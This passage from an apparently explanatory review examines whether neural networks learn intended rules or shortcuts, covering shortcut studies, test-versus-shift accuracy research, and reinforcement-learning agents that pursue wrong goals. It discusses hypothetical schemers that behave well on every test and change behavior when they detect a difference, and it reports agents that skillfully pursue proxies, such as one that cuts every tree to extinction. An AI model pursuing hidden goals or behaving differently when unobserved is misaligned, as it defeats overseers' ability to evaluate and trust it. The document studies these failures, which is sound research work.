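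Size may help more generally. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) report in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that larger language models trained from different seeds become more alike late in training, while smaller ones never do. But they measured average agreement in next-token predictions, which can hide large disagreements on rare prompts.

### Larger and pre-trained models

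Pre-training can make the intended rule easier to learn. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes an experiment on photographs of cats and dogs in which the animals' color was correlated with their species. A small network trained from scratch relied mostly on color. The same network relied mostly on species if it was first trained on ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs. This fits the earlier suggestion that a network that already had a coin detector would need only a few more bits to pursue coins.

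But a model pre-trained on a lot of text can still learn a new shortcut. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) further trained OLMo-2, a family of language models pre-trained on trillions of tokens, on simple facts, such as which country a place is in or who wrote a book. They used a different grammatical pattern for each kind of fact, so the models could use a prompt's grammar to predict the kind of answer required.

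On prompts with the usual pattern, the versions trained to follow instructions were right 92 to 94 percent of the time. When a prompt about one kind of fact used the usual pattern of another kind, accuracy fell to between 40 and 51 percent, and the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, did no better than the smallest, with 1 billion. When key words were replaced with their opposites but the pattern stayed the same, the models still gave the original answer at least 90 percent of the time.

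This shortcut was planted, like the digits joined to the vehicles, so the experiment shows what large models can learn from lopsided data but not how common such data are. The researchers also tested models on existing tasks, with mixed results. On prompts reworded with synonyms, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2's accuracy on a sentiment task fell from 85 to 48 percent when the prompt followed another task's pattern. Llama-4-Maverick, a much larger model, fell only from 84 to 81 percent on an inference task.

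The recent evidence on word overlap is more limited. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training still scores 84.6 percent on MNLI and about 9.5 percent on HANS pairs where word overlap misleads, which confirms the old result for an old model. A method that finds shortcuts and trains the model to depend on them less raised the HANS score to 54 percent and lowered the MNLI score by less than one point. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) tests newer language models from the LLaMA and Qwen families, trained on a small part of MNLI. Another training method improved their HANS scores, mostly on pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first, so ordinary training had left some errors there. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models handle inferences from metaphors better when the two sentences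 share more of their wording. This is only a correlation, and paraphrases with less overlap could be harder for other reasons.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) presents a test of 124 kinds of misleading correlation for models that take both images and text. The best of 15 models available in mid-2025 scored 37.1 percent. This figure overstates the problem because the researchers built the test from questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. Further training on artificial examples of such correlations raised performance to 78.4 percent, and the improvement appeared to extend to situations outside that training. If so, disambiguating examples can teach a model something general about avoiding shortcuts, which is more encouraging than BERT's results on passive sentences.

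### Wrong rules and wrong goals

Counting functions would also have predicted these failures badly. MNLI has three possible answers, and HANS treats two of them as "does not follow." A function picked at random from all those that fit the training pairs would therefore be right on about two thirds of the pairs where the shortcut misleads. BERT was right on only 4 to 16 percent of them, depending on the version of the shortcut, because it consistently applied a rule that was wrong for those pairs. Belrose and Pope's objection to weighting all functions equally thus holds outside the training distribution too. But although these networks didn't behave arbitrarily, they still didn't learn the intended rule.

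The experiments also strengthen the reply, because theory had shown only that a network with the wrong rule could do well on the training distribution. On HANS and in the tests on photographs, networks relied on shortcuts after ordinary training on ordinary datasets.

These experiments don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use or how much harm they do. The researchers chose each shift to break a shortcut that they had planted or already suspected, and some of the test inputs, such as cats with elephant skin, don't occur in real life. A score near zero on HANS is good evidence that a model uses word overlap, but it is a poor estimate of how often the model would be wrong about sentences people actually write. Shifts that nobody designed to break a particular shortcut give a better estimate.

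A classifier also has no goal in the sense that matters for the dispute, because it doesn't choose labels for their consequences. The nearest parallel to a wrong goal is an ability that a network has but does not use, much as an agent might recognize a coin and still run past it. Earlier research had found that the same version of BERT could match verbs to their subjects, which requires some grasp of the difference between subjects and objects. Yet it got none of the subject-object swaps right in the first HANS experiment. McCoy and colleagues think that BERT probably had the relevant information, but that MNLI had not made clear how to apply it.

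The parallel does not extend to schemers. BERT's shortcut fails on HANS because the model treats the new sentence pairs like the old ones, whereas a schemer would change its behavior because it detected a difference.

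## Whether test accuracy predicts accuracy under shift across many models

A held-out test measures only in-distribution generalization. But for many shifts that nobody designed to break a shortcut, its score also predicts with surprising precision how a model will do on data from another source. This is the best empirical evidence against the claim that the two kinds of generalization diverge, because it suggests that whatever helps a network on new cases from the training distribution also helps it on data from other sources.

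### One point for each model

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared more than 3,000 trained models. For each pair of datasets, they trained models on one dataset, then measured each model's accuracy on held-out examples from that dataset and on examples from the other. They plotted each model as a point, with held-out accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy under the shift on the vertical axis. The models differed in architecture, size, random seed, length of training and number of training examples. Some used older methods, such as random forests, rather than neural networks.

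Both axes use a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An accuracy of 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 98 percent becomes about 2. This stretches the ends, so the step from 98 to 99 percent is about eleven times as long as the step from 50 to 51. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line on these axes. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

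| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a close imitation of the original | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures of the same ten categories from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a close imitation of the original | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
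| Wildlife photographs (pre-trained models) | Photographs from other camera traps | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs (models trained from scratch) | Photographs from other camera traps | 63 | 0.536 |

Training a CIFAR-10 model for longer, or on more examples from the same source, moved its point along the line relating test accuracy to accuracy under shift, but not off it. This relationship is far more regular than learning theory requires. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues only limits how far the two accuracies can differ, and the limit is loose when the distributions are far apart.

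Test accuracy predicted accuracy under shift less well for some shifts. In Camelyon17, models detect tumors in tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95 percent held-out accuracy scored between about 50 percent, which is chance, and 95 percent on images from a new hospital. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relation, to an $R^2$ of 0.44, but $R^2$ was 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

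Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why lines occur. Two classes form two clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and also moves them in a random direction. For any linear classifier that depends only on the training data,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{held-out accuracy}),$$

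and the approximation improves as the number of dimensions grows. A random direction in such a space is almost at right angles to whatever a particular classifier relies on, so the shift affects all classifiers by the same rule. The result can fail if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction.

That condition matters for the dispute about goals. Moving the coin changes exactly the feature that "go right" relies on, so the shift is far from a random direction. A schemer would fit the model even less well, because it would choose when to behave differently.

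### Training accuracy or test accuracy

Belrose and Pope cite these results in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* as evidence that networks almost always learn genuine patterns. They say a network's training performance predicts its test performance very well, even when the test cases differ noticeably from the training cases. A commenter pointed out that the graphs compare accuracy under shift with held-out accuracy, not with training accuracy. Training accuracy might be a worse predictor, because it can't reveal overfitting and some of the models had probably overfitted.

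Belrose doubted it would make much difference. She added that the comparison in the graphs is the relevant one for alignment, since developers can easily hold out part of their data. But testing a model directly in a situation where it could really take over might be a problem.

The commenter was right about the graphs, and the difference is probably larger than Belrose expected. Large networks can fit even random labels almost perfectly, so networks that generalize well and networks that generalize badly may all have training accuracies near 100 percent. But Belrose's second point is correct. The graphs are direct evidence about what to infer from success on held-out cases, which is the subject of the dispute. They are separate evidence from the overfitting precedent, which concerns the earlier step from training examples to held-out ones.

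Another commenter questioned whether holding out data is so easy. If every important event produces ten nearly identical news articles, a random split puts articles about the same event in both the training and test sets. A model could then pass the test and still be very bad at predicting new events. Developers can filter out exact copies, but rephrased ones are harder to catch. Near-duplicates may also explain some of the scatter on Camelyon17, where many images come from the same slide. Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 and found that filling the test set with near-duplicates made accuracy under shift much less predictable. Filling the training set with them had a smaller effect.

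### A tight line and a large drop

A model's shifted accuracy can be easy to predict and still be low. Suppose that every model lies exactly on the line

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = \Phi^{-1}(\text{held-out accuracy}) - 1,$$

so that $R^2$ is 1. The accuracies are then as follows.

| Held-out accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 44% | 36 |
| 90% | 61% | 29 |
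| 95% | 74% | 21 |
| 99% | 91% | 8 |

The model with the best held-out score is also the best under the shift, but even that model makes about nine times as many errors under the shift as on the held-out test. A real example is ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects in unusual settings. Earlier research found a linear trend between ordinary test accuracy and accuracy on ObjectNet too, but the networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained were right only about a third as often on ObjectNet as on the ordinary ImageNet test.

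The best reason for optimism in the table is also that the drop shrinks as held-out accuracy rises. On this line, a model with 99.99 percent held-out accuracy would score 99.7 percent under the shift. If such lines held everywhere, improving held-out accuracy would eventually solve the problem. But this reasoning does not help with a proxy that is never wrong in training, such as "go right."

### When better test scores go with worse results

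Higher held-out accuracy can also go with lower accuracy under shift. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks for Camelyon17 that differed only in their seed. They retrained the last layer of each many times, varying the new seed and the number of passes through the data. Among versions of the same network, those with slightly higher held-out accuracy were usually less accurate on the new hospital's images. The differences were small, so the researchers also used a training method that pushes models to rely on different features, which produced a much wider range of models and made the decline obvious. Accuracy at the new hospital first rose with held-out accuracy, then peaked and fell.

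Teney and colleagues found inverse relations, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets. They think earlier studies missed these relations because they compared different architectures, which often behave alike. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one graph, the decline disappeared. Researchers who keep only the model with the best held-out score can't observe a trade-off either.

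An inverse relation can arise when models use a shortcut that improves test accuracy but misleads them under shift. Teney and colleagues prove, for a simple linear model, that using one more such feature lowers error on the training distribution and raises it under a large enough shift. They expect test accuracy and accuracy under shift to rise together when shifts are mild, and this relation to weaken or reverse as shifts grow and more features become misleading. They also say it is difficult to estimate how often inverse relations occur, so their results refute a universal rule that the two accuracies rise together, but don't show that this pattern is rare.

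Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, connect the reversal to memorization. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which they made the region of the world correlate with the label, and they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher held-out accuracy went with lower accuracy on a test set without that correlation. The relation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker among networks that had not fitted all the noisy labels.

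To fit a wrong label, a network has to use some irrelevant detail of the example. Doing so may barely affect held-out accuracy but substantially lower accuracy when a shift changes those details. In a simulation with a linear model, adding data always raised held-out accuracy, but when some labels were wrong, it lowered accuracy under the shift. At a given error rate, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize.

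This result complicates the overfitting precedent, in which networks surprised theorists by memorizing noise and still doing well on held-out tests. Here, the harm from memorizing appears only under distribution shift. However, the satellite experiment used an extreme amount of noise and a planted shortcut.

### What the test datasets contain

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the rising lines come from the choice of test datasets. They derive conditions that a shift must meet to reveal whether a model relies on a shortcut, and find that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited show the line, so they consider those datasets poor tests for shortcuts.

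Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem with a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. If a second hospital's images also included treated patients, the model could score well there while relying on the tube. It would fail on undiagnosed patients, who need it most.

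The rising lines are still some evidence for Belrose and Pope's view. Researchers collected many of these datasets without a particular shortcut in mind, and if most such shifts leave shortcuts intact, many of the shifts that occur in actual use may too. Dismissing every dataset that shows the line would also be unfair, because then no result of this kind could count as evidence of robustness. But these datasets are not a random sample of the situations in which people will use AI systems, so we can't use the share that show a line to estimate how often shortcuts will do harm.

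Averaging over shifted examples can also hide subsets on which models with higher held-out accuracy do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. They then searched for such subsets and checked each one on models not used in the search. The table gives the largest subset they report with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the subset.

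| Dataset | Shifted examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects, from four photograph collections | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects, from photographs to sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

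For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on the subset. A relation can reverse on three quarters of the cases and still be positive overall if accuracy changes much more on the remaining cases. Suppose a new model's accuracy is 2 points lower than the old one's on 77 percent of cases and 20 points higher on the rest. Its overall accuracy is then about 3 points higher, because $0.77 \times (-2) + 0.23 \times 20 \approx 3.1$.

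Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the hardest examples had a correlation near zero, so the reversed subsets are not just collections of difficult or mislabeled cases. In the X-ray data, models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. For most of the datasets, however, nobody knows what the examples in a reversed subset have in common. The search also looks for the worst case, and no hospital would receive exactly the patients it selects. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the conference version of the paper that the line "can be" an artifact of averaging, which is more cautious than the other version, where they write that it "is often" one.

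### Language models

Large-scale pre-training makes the comparison harder to interpret. Salaudeen's group also tested models that match images with text and had not been trained specifically on these datasets. Across those models, the correlation stayed positive even on the reversed subsets. They warn against interpreting this as robustness, because the held-out and shifted images may both have been new to the models, or both may have been in their pre-training data.

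In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to 32 billion parameters on a few examples of natural language inference, the task that BERT learned from MNLI, and tested each model on seven other datasets. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model in each family after training on 128 examples from the SNLI dataset. Guessing would score 50 percent.

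| Test set | OPT, 30 billion | OLMo 2, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (held-out examples) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI (same task, more varied text) | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail (science questions) | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| HANS (misleading word overlap) | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI (written to fool models) | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| PAWS (scrambled paraphrases) | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT and OLMo 2 did almost equally well on the held-out examples and on MNLI. But OPT scored 16 points higher on SciTail, and OLMo 2 scored 20 points higher on PAWS.

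Boglioni and colleagues then followed each model through training. At each checkpoint they used held-out accuracy to predict accuracy on every shifted test, and calculated how far the model was above or below the prediction. Models that beat the prediction on one shifted test did not generally tend to beat it on the others, as they would if robustness were a single quality. Two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models were no more consistent. The experiment covered only one task, and its models are small by current standards. Still, the results are a reason not to treat success on any one shifted test as evidence about shifts in general.

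Probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a network's internal state, can fail in the same way. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tests probes that estimate a writer's proficiency in a language from the internal states of Qwen models. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the probes beat a baseline by an average of 0.141 on texts from familiar collections, but by only 0.043 on texts from other collections. They seem to have relied partly on clues such as topic. A probe for goals would have the same problem, because a signal that accompanies "get the coin" on every training level might equally well represent the wall.

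### Competence and aims

Suppose that researchers train many agents for the coin game, some for longer than others, and that every one of them learns to go right. The agents differ only in how well they get past pits and enemies. The researchers then move the coin, and on half the new levels it happens to lie in the path of an agent going right. If we ignore that a nearer coin is easier to reach, the results look like this:

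| Agent | Coin at the wall | Coin moved |
|---|---|---|
| Briefly trained | 60% | 30% |
| Trained for longer | 80% | 40% |
| Fully trained | 96% | 48% |

The agents' test scores perfectly predict their scores under shift, although every agent has the wrong goal. If they had all learned to get the coin, the relation would be just as tight, but their scores wouldn't drop under shift. A tight relation shows that the models respond to the shift in similar ways. This fits Zack Davis's view that training is regular, but it doesn't show whether the rule the models share is the intended one.

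The size of the drop is more informative, provided that the possible rules lead to different behavior under the shift. If the designers redrew the scenery and left the coin at the wall, agents with either goal could score equally well. Many of the shifts where test accuracy closely predicts shifted accuracy resemble this one, because they change how things look while the features that models rely on keep predicting the right answer.

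Accuracy is ambiguous even under a shift that separates the rules. An agent that falls into a pit and an agent that runs skillfully past the coin both fail the level, so accuracy alone can't show whether an agent has lost an ability or is using it for a different goal. Accuracy measures competence at the task the designers set, so a schemer that gave the right answer on every test would appear at the top right of the graph, beside a model with exactly the intended goal.

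People who worry about goal misgeneralization already expect competence to carry over to new situations, because a system that became helpless in them could not competently pursue the wrong goal. Miller and colleagues' results are good evidence that competence does carry over, but they count against the worry only where pursuing a different goal would have lowered the score.

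## Experiments on the goals of reinforcement learning agents

In a game, researchers can watch where an agent goes as well as how it scores, so they can test its goal separately from its abilities. The first experiments of this kind date from 2022 and used small networks. In 2025 and 2026, researchers studied when training allows an agent to learn the wrong goal and whether anyone can predict which goal it will learn.

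### Lost abilities and wrong goals

Langosco and colleagues made the distinction precise by comparing two explanations of a path through an environment. The path comes either from a "device," which reacts to whatever is in front of it by a fixed rule, or from an agent pursuing a goal. Averaging over many possible rules and goals gives the path a probability under each explanation. They define goal misgeneralization as a case where reward in the new environment is low and the goal-directed explanation is more probable.

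The researchers checked this definition on scripted paths through a simple grid. Paths that led efficiently to where the goal had been in training, although it had since moved, got a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. Paths that wandered at random unless they met a memorized route got a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in video games the researchers counted outcomes instead. They classed dying or getting stuck as a failure of ability, and reaching the end of the level without the coin as a failure of goal.

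| Game | Training levels | Changed levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Coin at the far right | Coin anywhere within reach | Generally ran past it to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89 percent of the time |
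| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The results held across several random seeds, so chance in training does not explain them. In the maze with the line, the agent could not rely on position and had to choose between matching color and matching shape. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers cared about lines rather than yellow things, and the agent's training gave no evidence of which they wanted. The 89 percent figure comes from 102 runs and leaves out those in which the agent had to cross the line to reach the gem.

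In keys and chests, unlike the other games, the proxy was never a perfect substitute for the intended goal. Only opening a chest earned reward, and each chest used up a key. While keys were scarce, collecting every one was a good strategy. Once they were plentiful, half of them were useless, but the agent still made detours to collect them. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory, in a corner of the screen.

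The coin agent's goal was also less unified than "go right" suggests. The actor, the part of the network that chooses actions, had learned to move right, but the critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the actor, had learned to value the end wall. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside that wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

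This fits a claim in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that an objective represented inside a system may have little to do with the goal that best describes its behavior. But the support is limited, because the critic only guides training and doesn't choose actions afterwards. A system that used its critic to plan might well have stopped at the wall.

### What moving the coin shows

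Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place on some share of the training levels. As that share rose, the agents missed fewer coins on the changed levels, and randomizing the coin's place on 2 percent of the training levels was enough for a large improvement.

Zack Davis cited this result against counting arguments, since a vast number of strange rules would also have fitted the varied levels. Suppose that on each of 1,000 new levels with the coin moved, the agent either gets the coin or runs past it. There are $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$, possible combinations of outcomes, all compatible with the training record, and in nearly all of them the agent gets the coin on about half the levels. The agents instead learned to pursue the coin in general.

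Equal weighting does no better with the original agents, which had only encountered coins beside the wall in training. It again predicts mixed behavior, with the agent getting about half the coins, but these agents ran past the coin somewhat consistently. So it predicts neither the intended goal nor the unintended one.

Davis's phrase "a couple percent" makes the number of disambiguating levels sound smaller than it was. These agents normally trained on 100,000 levels, so 2 percent is 2,000, whereas the idealized Bayesian learner needed only three. The researchers tried no smaller share, so fewer might have been enough.

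The problem was harder to fix in the cheese maze. The researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region. Agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In a replication of the coin experiment by Shah and colleagues, a similar change worked much better. Agents that trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20 percent of each level learned to get coins anywhere.

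Steven Byrnes replies that coin agents are far too weak to scheme. His point also limits what varying the training levels can achieve. A schemer would get the coin on every training level, wherever the designers put it, so more varied levels would not distinguish it from an agent with the intended goal.

The experiment still has some bearing on schemers. Many rules would have earned full reward on the varied levels, and training settled on an orderly one. Training would also have to select between a schemer and a model with the intended goal when both earn the same reward. But a schemer's rule could be orderly too, so the coin experiment doesn't show which of the two training would produce. Byrnes was not sure that scheming was a good way to think about the best language models available when he wrote.

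### Following the wrong partner

Shah and colleagues add to the definition the condition that the system must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would make it perform the task well. Otherwise, the failure counts as a lack of ability.

In one case, Shah and colleagues used an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. It moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and has to visit colored spheres in an order it doesn't know at first. Correct visits earn a reward and incorrect ones a penalty. During training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then replaced this partner with one that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following and did far worse than a random agent, even though it could observe its own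 past rewards. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Getting stuck usually does little harm, but skillfully following a bad partner led to a steady stream of penalties.

In another experiment, the environment stayed the same and only the episodes were longer in testing than in training. An agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy a monster on contact. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around and shields were worth having. In tests lasting 200 steps, it often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its preference for shields was partial, since it still took some apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like agents trained on episodes of 200.

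A third case tests whether continued training will correct a wrong goal. The agent earns reward for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it was skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to hold back. When the researchers made it impossible for trees to grow back once all were gone, the agent still drove them to extinction, and no later learning could help. The regular retraining that Nora Belrose had pointed to corrected the agent only after it had done the damage, and only when the trees could grow back.

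Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to display the failure, so the examples are little evidence of how common it is. They suggest varying features that stayed constant in training and measuring how often a wrong goal appears.

### When training permits a wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved results about two training objectives instead of searching for examples. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize average reward over the training distribution. Suppose that total reward on any level lies between 0 and 1, and that a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels are distinguishing. On each of these levels, some policy optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible true reward by more than $C$. Training is never perfect, so suppose it produces some policy whose average reward is within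 $\epsilon$ of the best.

If $\alpha \le \epsilon$, at least one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and loses more than $\beta C$ of the true reward there. A policy that ignores the true goal loses at most 1 on a distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance. For example, suppose 1 percent of training levels and all deployment levels are distinguishing, the tolerance is 0.01, and $C = 0.9$. Then a policy that is nearly optimal in training can lose more than 90 percent of the available reward in deployment.

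The alternative objective uses regret, which is the best reward possible on a level minus the reward the policy gets. An adversary picks the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and training tries to make that worst case as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\,\bigl[\,V^*(\theta)-V(\pi,\theta)\,\bigr],$$

where $V^*(\theta)$ is the best expected reward on level $\theta$ and $V(\pi,\theta)$ is what policy $\pi$ gets. A policy that plays every level perfectly has zero regret everywhere. Any policy within $\epsilon$ of this ideal therefore has regret of at most $\epsilon$ on every level, and it loses at most $\epsilon$ under any mixture of levels. In the coin game, the adversary would respond to an agent that goes right by moving the coin, and would keep moving it until the agent learned to get it.

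The result about ordinary training shows only that a wrong goal is possible. The theory doesn't predict what training will do, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately left out inductive bias. The guarantee for minimax regret assumes that someone can generate the distinguishing levels and that the reward on those levels is correct.

The researchers trained agents in three grid mazes. In one the cheese was usually in a corner, in another it was usually on a dish, and the third was a version of keys and chests. Ordinary training drew new levels throughout from a fixed distribution, and the researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels, starting at zero. In the corner maze and in keys and chests, agents learned the wrong goal until that share reached about 10 percent. In the dish maze, 1 percent was enough to prevent this. Below these thresholds the agents still did well on ordinary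 levels, so they had not overfitted.

Training longer in the dish maze helped only slightly. Unlike the idealized Bayesian learner, these agents kept pursuing the proxy when distinguishing levels were too small a share of the total, even though they kept encountering such levels. The 2 percent share that worked in the coin game is therefore not a general rule.

The researchers compared ordinary training with two approximations of the adversary. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and replays them, and the other also makes small random edits to stored levels. In the corner maze, every version of these methods taught the intended goal when 1 percent of the levels were distinguishing. When the researchers supplied the best possible score for each level, the editing method worked in all three mazes at every positive share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to one level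 in 100,000. It could work even when the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels, if the edits could create them.

Such scores are not usually available. When the editing method had to estimate regret from the agent's best previous score on a level, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests environment. High scores are hard to reach by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimates missed much of the regret. The adversary can amplify a rare signal that the agent has the wrong goal only if it can detect that signal.

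### Preferences among new objects

Most of these experiments test whether an agent has the intended goal. Brown and Young test more broadly whether an agent's training history predicts what it will pursue in new situations. Their agents navigated small random mazes toward an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one goal object, and others trained on one and then on another. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward. Brown and Young trained 298 agents in total, using 190 distinct training pipelines by their count.

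They then measured each agent's preferences on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including a color and two shapes that had never been goals. Training didn't determine how an agent should choose between, say, a green ring and a blue diamond, so its choices could have been erratic or circular, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

To check whether each agent's preferences were coherent, the researchers gave every object a score for that agent, with the difference between two scores setting the odds that the agent would choose one object over the other. Excluding near-ties, scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted which object it would reach more often in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs. If an agent's preference in each pair had been an independent coin flip, the figure would have been about 50 percent. The agents' preferences were therefore largely coherent, although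 no one had trained them to be.

Shape usually mattered more than color, but not always. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red things, while one trained on a red diamond gave more weight to red. Black, the color of the maze walls, had the least influence. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the kind of image-processing network they used. But Langosco and colleagues' agent used a network of the same broad kind and preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so such networks don't always prefer shape. How strongly an agent responds to a feature seems to depend on the particular color or shape.

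Early goals also persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded either. When the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew and the agent learned a weaker preference for the new one. For example, training on a red cross after a red diamond strengthened the preference for red but produced a much weaker preference for crosses than training on the red cross alone. The agent could already earn reward by pursuing red, so it had less to learn from the new shape. This resembles blocking in animal learning, in which an animal that already relies on one signal learns little about a second signal that accompanies it.

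### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, predicts these preferences without examining the network. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten adjustable numbers, $w$, and simulates how training would change those numbers.

1. A list of ten entries, $\phi$, describes each object by marking its color and its shape.
2. The simulated agent assigns the object the value $v = \phi \cdot S w$. The matrix $S$ is the same for every agent. It sets how fast each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another.
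3. If objects A and B are present, the predicted probability of reaching A first is $e^{v_A}/(e^{v_A}+e^{v_B}+1)$. The 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. For each stage of training, the method adjusts $w$ by gradient ascent to raise the probability $p$ of reaching that stage's goal. The quantity it maximizes is $p + \tau h(p)$, where $h(p)$ is largest at $p = 1/2$ and keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The next stage starts from the resulting $w$.
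5. The method compares its predictions with the real agents' choices and adjusts $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ to reduce the error.

Step 5 fits only 57 numbers, which all 298 agents share. If a simulated stage runs until nothing changes, the goal's value settles at $1/\tau$. With the fitted $\tau$ of 0.698, that value is about 1.43, so a simulated agent alone with its goal object reaches the object about 81 percent of the time.

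The table shows how the patterns arise from the formulas. It gives the values that simulated agents would assign to three objects with the published $S$ and $\tau$, assuming for simplicity that $w$ starts at zero and every stage runs to completion.

| Training | Red ring | Blue cross | Blue diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.35 | 0.90 | −0.12 |
| Red diamond | 0.68 | −0.24 | 0.60 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.24 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
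| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

After training on a red cross, a cross of the wrong color has a higher value than a red object of the wrong shape. After training on a red diamond, a red object of the wrong shape has a slightly higher value than a diamond of the wrong color. A second stage of training on the red cross barely lowers the blue diamond's value, because that stage changes $w$ only in the direction that raises the value of a red cross, which has little effect on blue diamonds. In the last row, the blue cross has a value of 0.28 instead of 0.90, because the red cross already had some value for being red when the second stage began.

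In 87.71 percent of clear-cut pairs, the method fitted to all the data picked the object that the agent reached more often. Accuracy was 79.03 percent when the researchers left out the probability of reaching neither object and compared only the relative preference between the two. On the first measure, a version that ignored everything before the last stage of training scored 77.28 percent, and one that used both goals but not their order scored 87.10 percent. The order of past goals therefore mattered much less than the full list of them.

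The method also worked on training pipelines it had not been fitted to. Its error was 0.151 on the full data and 0.153 on held-out pipelines, compared with 0.368 for assigning equal probability to A, B and neither. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted agents with two stages with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities.

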